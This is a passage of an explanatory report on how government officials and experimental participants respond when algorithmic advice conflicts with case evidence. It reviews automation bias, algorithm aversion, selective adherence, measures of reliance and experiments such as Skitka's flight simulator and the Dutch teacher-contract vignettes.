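# How officials respond to algorithmic advice that conflicts with other warning signals

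## Warning signals and how responses to them are measured

Government officials increasingly make decisions with algorithmic advice, meaning a score, prediction, recommendation or suggested answer that software gives to the person who makes the final decision. This advice can conflict with other evidence. In an invented example, a caseworker in a city benefits office reviews the file of a man who receives housing support. The office's software has given him a fraud score of 88 out of 100 and recommends stopping his payments because he seems to have an undeclared job. Four pages into the file, a letter from the employer states that the job ended in March, before he applied. The caseworker can follow the recommendation, reject it, or take time to try to reach the employer by phone.

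A decision-support tool is software that gives an official algorithmic advice but leaves the decision to the official. Courts use these tools to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, police forces use them to decide where to patrol, and welfare agencies use them to look for fraud and for children at risk. The official is meant to provide human oversight, a rule or practice under which a person checks algorithmic output and can reject it. Whether this protects anyone depends on what the official does when the output is wrong and other available information suggests that it is. Psychologists, economists, computer scientists and scholars of public administration have studied this question, and their findings can look contradictory. Some report that people follow machines against the evidence in front of them, while others report that people ignore good advice. Part of this disagreement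 is real, but a good part comes from differences in how researchers count these responses.

The letter in the caseworker's file is a warning signal, meaning any information available to the official that suggests the advice may be wrong. Contrary evidence like this letter bears on one case, and anyone who reads the file can find it, including an appeals body a year later. The official's own judgment is harder to document. A caseworker who has interviewed the man and believed him has information that the software lacks, but she may be unable to write down what convinced her, and she can mistake a stereotype for experience. An official can recognize a visible absurdity with hardly any knowledge of the case, such as a debt larger than the claimant's lifetime earnings or a four-year-old listed as an employee. News that the system is faulty, such as a memo about a broken data feed or a run of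 complaints from colleagues, is a reason to trust every output less, including those that happen to be right.

Advice is congruent when it agrees with the official's own judgment or the other evidence in the case, and incongruent when it disagrees. Most research focuses on incongruent advice, because when an official agrees with a tool, researchers cannot tell whether she relied on it.

### Four outcomes

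Adherence means deciding as the advice recommends, and overriding means deciding against it. The advice may be right or wrong in either case, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The official follows the advice | The official overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Correct decision | Mistake: the official rejected good advice |
| **The advice is wrong** | Mistake: the official accepted bad advice | Correct decision, if the official picks the right alternative |

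When a tool flags some files and not others, this report treats the absence of a flag as advice to leave a file alone, and an official who does so has followed that advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI assistance, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice.

An override can be a sign of healthy independence, but overriding can lower accuracy even when an official spots a tool's mistakes better than chance. Suppose a tool gives the right answer in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and an official overrides it in 20 cases, 8 of which it got wrong. She has caught twice as many mistakes as she would have by overriding at random, but she has also reversed 12 correct recommendations. She makes 76 correct decisions, whereas following the tool every time would have given 80. With two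 possible answers, overriding improves accuracy only when more than half of the overridden advice was wrong. With more than two, that share must be higher, because she must also find the right replacement.

### Automation bias in the cockpit

Concern that people follow machines too readily developed in aviation psychology in the 1990s, as computers took over the monitoring of engines and flight paths. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of aircraft with computerised "glass" cockpits. They used the title phrase for errors that occur when people treat automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias has since come to mean following automated advice too readily, by disregarding contrary information or not looking for it. It can lead people to act on wrong automated advice (a commission error) or fail to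 act because the automated system gave no alert (an omission error).

For these terms, later work most often cites *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), a laboratory experiment in which eighty students used a basic flight simulator. All of them had instruments, and half also had a computer that monitored the aircraft and gave instructions. The experimenters told everyone that the instruments were always accurate, and told the aided group that the computer was very reliable but could err. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that when the computer gave no alert about an event that the gauges plainly showed, the aided students missed it about 41% of the time. Students without the computer missed 3% of the same events. When the computer gave a false instruction that conflicted with the gauges, the aided students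 followed it about 65% of the time.

Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes in more detail what appears to be the same experiment, since its averages yield exactly these percentages. Each student flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target and pressing buttons when the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge entered the red. There were 100 such events. The computer handled 88 of them correctly, gave no prompt for 6, and gave a wrong instruction for the other 6. Students with the computer's help missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 events without prompts, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They followed an average of 3.92 of the 6 wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six.

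The aided students did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided students, though this result is less often repeated. By a rough calculation from Skitka's figures, the aided group gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events that the computer handled correctly, and the totals imply that it lost about 6 on the 12 that the computer mishandled. If the computer had been right less often and students had treated it the same way, the overall gain would have vanished at a reliability of around 80%. That figure is only indicative, because Skitka scored the silent events leniently, counting any button press, right or wrong, as having noticed. Still, the tool raised accuracy overall and caused many new mistakes where it failed, so measuring its effect requires looking at both the total and those 12 events.

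People's reported trust in a tool is a poor substitute for observing how they use it. The students who obeyed the computer thought it was only about 82% reliable, well below the true 94%. Skitka found more errors of both kinds among those who agreed that the computer allowed them to off-load responsibility. Aviation Today describes a similar gap between opinion and conduct among professional pilots. In a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, although they could have checked other indicators of fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

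Skitka used written scenarios to try to find out whether students in the simulator had looked at the gauges and discounted them or had never looked. Seventy students read about a pilot whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. They chose which engine to shut down under various stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average choice was 0.01. When people could see both signals and their reliability, they mostly followed the more reliable one. Skitka concluded that commission errors in the simulator came mainly from a failure to check. The inference is reasonable, though reading a page that states each source's reliability is very different from working in a cockpit, and even more different from working in a benefits office. Experiments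 on officials have a similar limitation if they use a vignette (a short written case) that puts the contrary evidence next to the score. They can detect only what people do with a warning signal once they have seen it, not whether they would find one such as the caseworker's letter on page four.

Two more of Skitka's scenarios involved a car with possible engine trouble and a nuclear reactor. In each, either the computer or the gauges indicated that action was needed, while the other source showed nothing wrong. Students leaned towards whichever source indicated a need for action. In the reactor scenario, the average was 0.36 towards the computer when it recommended a shutdown, and 0.38 towards the gauges when they indicated the need for one. Some apparent deference to machines may therefore be a preference for taking action, which matters for government tools designed to flag people for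 action.

These experiments are old, and they gave students an artificial task with an instrument defined as always correct, which no official has. The basic pattern has still held up in newer settings. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. In one experiment it cites, 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort, and when they held more favourable attitudes to AI. According to the report, the size of the effect varies with the task, the interface and how much people must answer for their decisions.

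Later researchers described two other patterns. Algorithm aversion, the reverse of automation bias, is rejecting sound advice because it comes from an algorithm. Selective adherence is following advice more often when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned. Researchers tested for it in experiments built around Dutch school-board decisions. An official prone to selective adherence could override advice at an ordinary rate overall and still treat one group of people worse than another.

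### Putting numbers on a response

The simplest measure is the adherence rate, the share of cases in which the official decides as the advice recommends. It is easy to collect but can mislead, because it includes cases in which the official would have made the same decision without the advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes this objection to studies that equate reliance with agreement. Suppose an official handles 100 cases and would have reached the recommended decision unprompted in 80 of them. In the other 20 she starts out disagreeing, and she switches to the recommended decision in 5. Her adherence rate is 85%, which suggests deference, but she followed the advice in only a quarter of the cases where it could have changed her decision. Any override rate drawn from a tool's logs has the same flaw.

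Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build this correction into their definition. For them the level of reliance is a conditional probability,

γ = Pr(final decision = advice, given that the advice differs from the person's own recommendation),

and in the example γ is 5 ÷ 20, or 25%. Measuring it requires knowing what the person would have decided alone, so experimenters usually ask for a first answer, show the advice, and ask again. The share of initial disagreements in which people change their answer to the advised one is called the switch fraction.

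Switching to the algorithm's advice can correct a mistake or introduce one, so some studies count these cases separately. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes cases in which the first decision was wrong and the advice right from those in which the first decision was right and the advice wrong. Suppose the official's 20 disagreements divide into 12 of the first kind and 8 of the second. If she switches in 3 of the 12, she accepts correct advice 25% of the time. If she switches in 2 of the 8, she rejects wrong advice 75% of the time. Most of her errors therefore come from keeping a wrong decision (9 cases) rather than switching to wrong advice (2 cases).

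Studies that compare groups often report an odds ratio instead of a difference in percentage points. The odds of adherence are the number of cases in which people followed the advice divided by the number in which they did not. If adherence is 90% in one group and 95% in another, a difference of 5 points, the odds are 9 and 19, and the odds ratio is 19 ÷ 9, or about 2.1. If adherence in the first group is 50%, the same odds ratio puts the second group at about 68%, a difference of 18 points. An odds ratio of 2.1 does not mean that people were twice as likely to follow the advice, and readers cannot tell from it how many decisions changed unless they also know the starting rate.

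When the decision is a number, such as a risk estimate or the length of a sentence, researchers can measure how far a person moves. The weight of advice is

weight of advice = |final − first| ÷ |advice − first|.

If an official first estimates a risk at 40%, then sees advice of 70% and settles on 49%, she has moved 9 of the 30 points toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.3. A value of 0 means that she kept her first estimate, and a value of 1 means that she adopted the advice.

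That example is close to typical. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, most of whom believed the advice came from other people. On average, participants moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested expertise. If two estimates are independent and equally good, the best policy is to take the midpoint, a weight of 0.5. People usually stop short of it, a tendency psychologists call egocentric discounting.

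Weight-of-advice studies give a very different impression from the flight simulator study, perhaps partly because of their procedure. They require every participant to make an estimate before seeing the advice. In the simulator, nobody asked the students to read the gauges first, and they seem to have skipped that step.

Because the formula uses absolute values, an official who reacts against the advice and moves from 40 to 31 also scores 0.3. The version that Bailey and colleagues use keeps the signs and would give −0.3. If the advice equals the first estimate, the denominator is zero and the case drops out. People overshoot the advice in about 6% of reported cases, according to *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, and researchers commonly reset those values to 1. An average can also hide how individuals responded. If seven officials in ten ignore the advice and three adopt it wholesale,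 the mean weight is 0.3, the same as if all ten had moved 30% of the way. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* traces this problem to earlier critics of the measure. An agency would need to respond differently to ten officials who each adjust an estimate slightly than to three who have stopped thinking about it.

### Compared with whom?

To tell whether a tool did harm, researchers need a comparison as well as these numbers. Two kinds are common. A source comparison tests whether people follow an algorithm more than a human adviser who gives the same advice. A no-advice comparison tests whether people decide differently with the advice than without it.

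In a hypothetical experiment, three randomly assigned groups of officials read the same file. One group also receives a wrong recommendation from an algorithm, another receives the same recommendation from a human expert, and the third receives no recommendation. In each of the first two groups, 30% of officials make the wrong decision, compared with 10% in the third. The source comparison, between the algorithm and expert groups, shows no difference, so an article could truthfully report no evidence that people defer to algorithms more than to human experts. The no-advice comparison, between the algorithm group and the group without a recommendation, shows that the algorithm's wrong advice raised the error rate by 20 percentage points.

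Both results are correct, but they inform different decisions. An agency considering replacing its in-house medical adviser with software needs the source comparison. If an agency's staff have so far decided alone and are about to see a score on their screens, it needs the no-advice comparison, because knowing that a human adviser would have misled them just as badly is of little use. The two comparisons can even support opposite conclusions. If the human expert's wrong recommendation had misled 40%, the source comparison would show people resisting the algorithm, although the algorithm would still have added 20 points of error.

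Comparing officials' decisions with and without the tool only in cases where its advice is wrong is also incomplete, because tools are often right. Suppose the tool in this experiment gives the right recommendation in 90% of real cases, and that right recommendations cut the officials' error rate from 10% to 4%. Across all cases, the error rate with the tool is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 30% = 6.6%, compared with 10% without it. The tool does serious harm when it is wrong but reduces mistakes overall, as the computer in the flight simulator did. Whether an agency should accept this tradeoff depends partly on who is affected by the new mistakes, which an average error rate doesn't show.

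### When following is the better bet

To call an official's response biased, a researcher needs a standard for how the official should have responded. The usual standard comes from Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief given new evidence. In its simplest form, the rule multiplies the initial odds by the strength of each new piece of evidence.

Return to the housing file. Suppose that half of the cases like this one turn out to involve undeclared work, so the prior odds are even, 1 to 1. Suppose the software recommends stopping payment four times as often when there is undeclared work as when there is none; its advice then favours fraud by 4 to 1. And suppose that a letter like the employer's turns up six times as often in the files of honest claimants, which is evidence of 6 to 1 the other way. If the two signals are independent, the odds of fraud are

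(1 ÷ 1) × (4 ÷ 1) × (1 ÷ 6) = 4 ÷ 6.

Odds of 4 to 6 give a probability of 4 ÷ 10, or a 40% chance that the advice is right. The letter outweighs the score only slightly, so a caseworker who rejected the recommendation as obviously mistaken would be overconfident. The result also depends on the starting odds. If three in every four such cases involved undeclared work, the same score and letter would leave a 67% chance that the advice is right.

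A warning that is probably wrong can still justify acting, because a false alarm and a miss are seldom equally harmful. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) models a decision-maker who acts when the odds that the warning is right exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. At odds of 4 to 6, acting is worthwhile if a miss is more than one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. That may well be the case for a visit to a child who could be in danger, but it is much harder to argue for cutting off a man's rent, particularly when a telephone call might settle the question.

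The letter adds its own factor to the calculation, whereas a memo about a broken data feed changes the factor for the advice. Suppose the software is right 80% of the time when it works, which produces the 4 to 1, and 50% of the time when it is broken, and there is an even chance it is broken today. Before the letter is considered, its advice then has a 65% chance of being right, and its strength as evidence falls from 4 to 1 to about 1.9 to 1. The letter lowers the chance that the advice is right to roughly 24%. An official who disregards a suspect tool entirely discards information, but one who keeps giving it full credit makes the larger error in this example.

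All of this assumed that, among honest claimants, the software is wrong equally often with or without a letter in the file, and that the same is true among dishonest claimants. This assumption of independence is often doubtful in government, because the tool and the official draw on the same records. Dependence can change the answer in either direction.

Suppose the software has already given the employer's letter proper weight, and its output amounts to an 80% probability of fraud. If the caseworker then lowers the score because of the letter, she counts the letter twice. She should keep the 80% figure and follow the advice unless she knows something more. Now suppose instead that the software and the letter both draw on the same payroll register, so that both tend to be wrong when the register is wrong. Let the software be right in 80% of cases, the letter in six out of seven, as before,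 and both at once in 75%, compared with about 69% if they were independent. Then only the software is right in 5% of cases, and only the letter in about 11%. When the two conflict, the chance that the advice is right is about 32%, compared with 40% if they were independent. When they agree, they are right 89% of the time, compared with 96% if they were independent. An official therefore needs to know what went into the score before she can tell how much her own evidence should count against it, and many tools do not show her.

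Agarwal and colleagues wrote this benchmark as an equation that allows for human error. The logarithm of the official's final odds equals *b* times the logarithm of the strength of the advice, plus *d* times the logarithm of the odds from her own evidence. A perfect Bayesian has *b* = *d* = 1 and judges the strength of the advice in light of what she already knows. They define automation bias as *b* greater than *d*, and automation neglect as *b* less than *d*. This is narrower than the psychologists' usage because it covers how people weigh evidence but not whether they looked for it. A caseworker who gives the score full weight and the letter half weight (*b* = 1, *d* = 0.5) estimates a 62% chance of fraud instead of the Bayesian's 40%, and stops the payments. One who gives the score half weight and the letter full weight estimates 25%.

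Agarwal and colleagues ran a diagnostic experiment in which 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays. Measured against a panel of five specialists, the AI predictions were more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing them did not improve the radiologists' average performance. The data best fitted a pattern of neglect, in which radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated its signal as independent of theirs, although both came from the same image.

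Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, found a related failing in a far more abstract task. Their 89 participants judged the direction of moving dots with help from seven artificial advisers, and the researchers calculated the best possible use of the advice on every trial. Participants relied more on the better advisers but gave their own judgment too much weight throughout, even when the experimenters told them exactly how good they and the adviser were. Neither study tested government officials, and in both experiments people had time to form their own view and were told to do so.

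A benchmark also changes what counts as evidence of over-reliance across a series of cases. By the usual definition, officials over-rely whenever they accept advice that turns out to be wrong. Guo and colleagues argue that this confuses bad judgment with bad luck. For example, suppose an official's first view conflicts with the tool in 100 yes-or-no cases. In 50 of them, the file contains no evidence against the advice, and the tool is right in 45. In the other 50, the file contains strong contrary evidence, and the tool is right in only 15. The best strategy with this information is to follow the tool in the first 50 cases and override it in the rest, which gives 80 correct decisions. An official who does this still accepts wrong advice 5 times and rejects right advice 15 times.

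Guo and colleagues split any shortfall from that ideal into two parts. One official follows the tool in 80 of the 100 cases, chooses sensibly which 20 to override, and gets 68 right. She loses 12 by following the tool too often. Another follows it in 50 cases, the ideal number, but ignores the files and gets 50 right. Guo and colleagues call this second shortfall a discrimination loss, meaning a failure to tell the cases where the tool is better from the cases where the person is. An adherence rate would not reveal it, because the second official follows the tool at the ideal rate. The two losses also have different remedies. When people misjudge the tool's accuracy, Guo and colleagues suggest showing them its accuracy on past cases. An official who knows how accurate the tool is but still does not read the file needs a reason to read it, or a screen that shows her page four.

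## Experiments in which a case file contradicts the score

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three survey experiments in the Netherlands, two with citizens and one with civil servants, that printed a contradictory warning signal next to the score. They are the most direct test so far of how people respond when a file contradicts an algorithm's score in a public-sector decision. About nine in ten participants decided against the score, and they were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. The experiments are good evidence of how people respond to a warning they can hardly miss, but they show less about whether algorithmic advice misleads officials in general than their main result suggests.

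### The Wysocki dismissal

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc drew on the case of Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher in the Washington, D.C., public schools. According to the Education Writers Association's *One Teacher Feels Impact of ‘Value-Added’ Evaluations*, her supervisor called her "creative" and "motivating", and an assistant principal urged her to share her techniques with other teachers. A few months later the district dismissed her because of a low value-added score. Such a score estimates a teacher's contribution to students' test results by comparing those results with predictions based on the students' earlier scores.

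Besides the classroom observations that contradicted Wysocki's score, the district had reason to suspect the data behind it. *When Value-Added Scores Don't Make Sense* (Loewus, 2012) relays a Washington Post report that more than half of her students had come from a school under investigation for an unusually high number of erasures on its tests. Wysocki said that some students with "advanced" scores from the year before arrived with no reading skills. If somebody had inflated those earlier scores, ordinary progress in her class would have looked like decline. She appealed, and the district upheld the dismissal. Jason Kamras, who created the evaluation system, called such a gap between scores and observations "quite rare" but said that it did not necessarily mean anything had gone wrong.

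Wysocki's case is a poor example of automation bias, though, because the rules left little for anyone to decide. According to Education Next (2022), the district's formula for teachers with value-added scores gave those scores a weight of 50% and classroom observations 35%. If both used the same scale, a teacher needed about 1.4 extra points on observations to offset each point lost on value-added. The district had fixed these weights before anyone watched Wysocki teach, and only the appeal left room for judgment. In the Dutch experiments, by contrast, a person made the choice.

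### Three teachers and one contract

In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's experiment, each participant had to choose which of a school's three teachers would not have their contract renewed. Each teacher had a predictive score from 1 to 10, and participants read that the predictions were 95% accurate. They also read an evaluation that contradicted the scores. Choosing the teacher with the lowest score counted as adherence. Some participants, selected at random, read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others read that a human consultant had. Everything else was the same, so any difference between the groups had to come from the label or from chance.

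| Participants | Followed the algorithm | Followed the consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Studies 1 and 2 pooled: citizens | 11.1% | 10.5% |
| Study 3: 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |
| Study 3: only civil servants unaware of government algorithms | 6.9% | 8.8% |

Among citizens, it made no detectable difference whether the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm or a consultant. Civil servants followed the algorithm less often than the consultant, with an odds ratio of 0.54. Few people followed either source, so this result depends on a small number of decisions. If equal numbers of civil servants saw each label, about 32 followed the algorithm and 58 followed the consultant.

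The citizen studies could have missed a modest effect. Even pooled, they had little chance of detecting an odds ratio below about 1.5, which at these rates means a rise from 10.5% to roughly 15%. A rough calculation, assuming equal-sized groups, puts the true difference between 2.5 points fewer and 3.7 points more people following the algorithm. A 3-point increase would be hard to detect in a survey, but it would mean 300 more decisions in line with the score in an agency with 10,000 conflicting files a year. The civil servants' results make such an effect less likely among them, at least at the time of the survey. A survey that asks for one decision cannot show whether officials come to trust these tools with repeated use, a possibility that leads Alon-Barkat and Busuioc to warn that it is too soon to dismiss automation bias.

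The larger limitation is that all three studies compared sources of advice, and nobody made the decision without a score. Some participants may have read the written evaluation differently and would have chosen the lowest-scored teacher even without a score. Others may have paid no attention. A participant who clicks at random picks that teacher a third of the time, so if one in ten did this, they would account for more than 3 of the 11 percentage points. The scores may also have swayed some people in a group that would otherwise have chosen almost unanimously. Without a no-advice comparison, it is impossible to tell how much of the 11% is due to each cause.

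The Dutch citizens did not obey the score wholesale. They followed it about a sixth as often as the students in Skitka's flight simulator followed the computer's wrong instructions. The tasks differ in many ways, but it probably matters a great deal that the students had to look away from a moving target to read the gauges, while the Dutch participants had the contrary evidence in front of them and no other task. The Dutch results fit Skitka's view that the simulator errors came mainly from a failure to check, so the 11% figure is not a sound estimate for a benefits office where the employer's letter is on page four of a long file.

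Recruiters responded differently to the label. *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?* compared how an algorithm and a human expert influenced working recruiters who were screening résumés. The recruiters said they trusted the human expert more, yet the paper reports that they relied on an inconsistent recommendation when it came from the algorithm. Résumé screening involves many small, subjective judgments, and a recruiter can be unsure what counts as a contradiction. The conflict was much easier to recognize in the school-board vignette. Generalizing from either experiment to officials as a whole would be unwise.

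### The name on the lowest score

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for selective adherence, a term they coined, in study 2, with 904 citizens. The teacher with the lowest score had either a typical Dutch name or a name that suggested a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Participants followed the score in 12.3% of cases when that teacher had the minority name and in 8.6% when the teacher had the Dutch name.

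This gap amounts to about 17 people if the groups were the same size. Its p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the name made no difference, was .042 in a one-sided test and .083 in a two-sided test. A one-sided test counts only effects in the predicted direction, here more adherence against the minority teacher. Researchers can defend using one if they committed to a prediction in advance, but they then can't draw conclusions from an effect in the opposite direction. Study 2 did not establish the effect by the more usual standard, a two-sided test with a threshold of .05.

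The effect ran the other way among civil servants in study 3, who followed the score against the minority teacher in 5.0% of cases and against the Dutch-named teacher in 8.3%. Again assuming equal groups, chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, less than 2% of the time. Merging the two samples would put adherence at about 8% for both names. That average describes neither group well, but it shows how little support the three studies give to selective adherence as a general tendency.

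In study 2, the minority teacher was worse off by 1 percentage point among participants who saw the algorithm's scores and by nearly 7 points among those who saw the human consultant's. The difference between these two gaps is uncertain. With around 226 people in each of the four cells, it is only about one and a half times its standard error, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc reported no significant difference between the sources. Still, the overall gap came almost entirely from the consultant's scores, so study 2 is weak evidence that people use *algorithms* to justify their prejudices.

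The minority name also always went with the lowest score, a problem that a bigger sample would not solve. A participant who would have dismissed the minority teacher without seeing any scores looks the same in the results as one who found the score persuasive because of the name. Suppose that a third group had seen only the written evaluation, and that 8% of them had dismissed the lowest-scored teacher when he had the minority name and 4% when he had the Dutch name. The score would then have raised dismissals by about 4 points for both, and the ethnicity gap would be discrimination that the score had not changed. If the gap without scores had been zero, selective adherence would be the better explanation. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities, which call for different remedies. An agency could reduce selective adherence by changing how staff see and use the score, but this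 would not reduce discrimination that occurs without the score.

### Tests of prejudice with and without a tool

In a later experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. The "applicants" were 528 members of the public who had already done sums for five minutes and played a game in which they could return borrowed money or keep it. Each professional chose between two applicants, for a job or a loan, twelve times, and earned money according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed.

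The professionals chose applicants without a tool, with a "fair" tool that ignored gender and nationality, or with a "generic" tool that used both and favoured men and Germans. Beforehand, they stated which kinds of applicants they preferred. If a tool gives people an excuse to act on their prejudices, these preferences should predict choices more strongly among people with a tool than among those without one. Gaudeul and colleagues found that the preferences did predict choices, but about equally strongly in all three groups.

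Gaudeul and colleagues nevertheless conclude that participants overrode the fair tool in favour of applicants they preferred, and followed the generic tool more often when it favoured the same applicants they did. The two findings are compatible. A banker who prefers lending to men will agree more often with a tool that favours men than with one that doesn't, even if neither tool ever changes her mind. Here again, the adherence rate doesn't distinguish agreement from influence, which is why the Dutch design needed a group without scores. On the best available comparison, much of the apparent selective adherence may be people acting on preferences they would have acted on anyway. But the participants were private-sector professionals in a paid game, and the advice did not conflict with a written evaluation, so this evidence weakens the hypothesis for government without refuting it.

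In the same experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues also warned everyone with the generic tool that it used gender and nationality, and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They told the other group that the fair tool minimized the effect of both. Participants followed the two tools equally often, but neither very closely. Even when a tool rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

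Although professionals followed the tools only loosely, the tools still changed who was disadvantaged. Professionals deciding without a tool tended to favour women. With the fair tool they no longer did, and with the generic tool they discriminated against women and against Italians. A small influence on each decision can have a clear effect on a group if it always acts in the same direction. Measuring only how often people followed the tool would have missed this effect.

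The professionals had reasons not to act on the warning. It concerned fairness, but their pay depended on performance. The generic models were also more accurate than the fair ones, at about 91% to 92% against 85%, and most participants would have earned significantly more by following every recommendation from either tool. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the tool. An official under pressure to meet a target might behave similarly. A notice that a tool is biased would give her reason for concern, but she would not know from it which recommendations to reject or what to do instead.

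### Noticing a bias that nobody points out

*Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) reports a harder test than the school-board task or the Joint Research Centre's experiment, because participants had to find the warning signal themselves. The study, conducted in Germany and prompted partly by the Dutch work, asked 260 participants to help fill two jobs, each with eight applicants. They saw short profiles with a suitability score from a simulated algorithm and could adjust any score with a slider. The applicants came in pairs with equal qualifications. For half the participants, the algorithm scored Turkish applicants 10 points lower than their German counterparts. These participants could see the evidence of bias, but they had to compare the two profiles in a pair to notice it.

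Afterwards, 54 of the 130 participants with the biased algorithm said that it had favoured Germans. So did 15 of the 130 whose algorithm was unbiased, which suggests that some of those 54 were guessing. Participants with the biased algorithm also changed its scores more than the other group changed theirs. By a rough calculation from the average corrections, they narrowed the gap between equally qualified German and Turkish applicants by about 4 points more than the other group did, out of the 10 that the algorithm had taken away, so more than half of the harm remained after human review.

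Many of these corrections seem to have come from people who never identified the pattern. Participants who moved the sliders further were no more likely to report a bias. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach suggest that some noticed individual scores that did not match qualifications without recognizing that the errors all hurt the same group. In an agency, a caseworker who fixes one odd score without reporting it helps one person but gives her managers no reason to investigate the tool.

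The German study offers only weak evidence of selective adherence. Of six correlations between attitudes toward Turkish people and the size of the corrections, one was statistically significant (absolute value 0.156, p = .012), and it accounts for about 2% of the variation. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach read it as a sign that people with warmer feelings toward Turks relied less on the algorithm. But the p-value fits a sample of all 260 participants, including the 130 whose algorithm had no bias to correct. The measure of correction also ignored direction, so lowering a Turkish applicant's score by 10 points counted as the same degree of independence from the algorithm as raising it by 10. A better test would be whether people with warmer attitudes raised the scores that the biased algorithm had lowered.

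The study found a somewhat stronger link between negative feelings toward Turks and failing to report a bias, but this analysis also seems to have used all 260 participants, including those with the unbiased algorithm, for whom reporting no bias was correct. Nearly half the participants were students, and more than three quarters had no experience in human resources, so the 41% does not estimate how many trained reviewers would spot the problem.

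Another hiring experiment in Germany was reported in *Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management to mitigate bias* (2022). Participants without recommendations chose many candidates of foreign appearance, but an AI recommendation for such a candidate made people less likely to choose that person. Selective adherence could explain why people ignored advice that contradicted a stereotype, but not why the advice counted against the candidate. The paper suggests algorithm aversion as the cause. Together, these experiments show that prejudice can affect decisions made with a tool, but they do not consistently support the idea that people follow advice only when it matches their prejudice.

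### Why the civil servants were different

The civil servants in study 3 followed the scores less than citizens had, especially when the scores came from an algorithm, and they were more lenient toward the minority teacher. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think much of this is explained by the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes. They ran the survey shortly after the scandal, when civil servants had fresh reasons to distrust algorithms and to worry about discriminating.

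The civil servants who did not know that government used algorithms offer a partial check. They followed the algorithm in 6.9% of cases and the consultant in 8.8%. This gap of about 2 points was not statistically significant, and it compares with nearly 4 points in the full sample. The averages imply that civil servants who did know followed the algorithm less than 4.8% of the time. Awareness seems to have been associated with distrust of the algorithm in particular, since the rate for the consultant hardly differed. This fits the scandal explanation. But awareness was not randomly assigned, and people who know about government algorithms may differ in their education, their jobs or how carefully they answer surveys. The test also had less power in the smaller group, so the lack of significance does not show that the gap disappeared.

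Social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, could produce the same results. A civil servant who had read months of news about officials discriminating against minorities could easily guess the purpose of a survey about a minority teacher, and sparing that teacher on a questionnaire has no consequences for the civil servant. Social desirability may also explain why the ethnicity gap reversed instead of just closing, though sincere caution about discrimination could do that too. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to study decisions with real consequences or use a survey whose purpose participants could not easily guess.

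Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also consider professional training, which teaches officials to give reasons for decisions and to read a whole file. This could make a written evaluation more persuasive to them than a bare number. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment with both AI and human advisers, found a similar difference between trained people and the public. Members of the public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of cases, while cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point did so in 3.9%. These rates are close to those of the Dutch citizens and civil servants, although the tasks had little in common.

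The cadets' results also show why a low adherence rate is ambiguous. Cadets and the public both rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Whatever made cadets better at resisting bad advice did not seem to make them similarly more willing to take good advice. In the school-board vignette, the score always contradicted the evaluation, so the results cannot show whether the civil servants were more discerning or just harder to persuade.

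The ethnicity gap changed by about 7 percentage points from study 2 to study 3, which is hard to attribute to chance. But both the participants and the political moment differed between the studies, and the three explanations can all be true. Surveying citizens after the scandal, or civil servants some years later, would help to separate them. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat describe a replication with a different purpose. It randomly makes some participants accountable for their decision before they make it.

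### Was it right to override a score that was 95% accurate?

So far, following the score has looked like the mistake. On the information in the vignette, it may have been the better choice.

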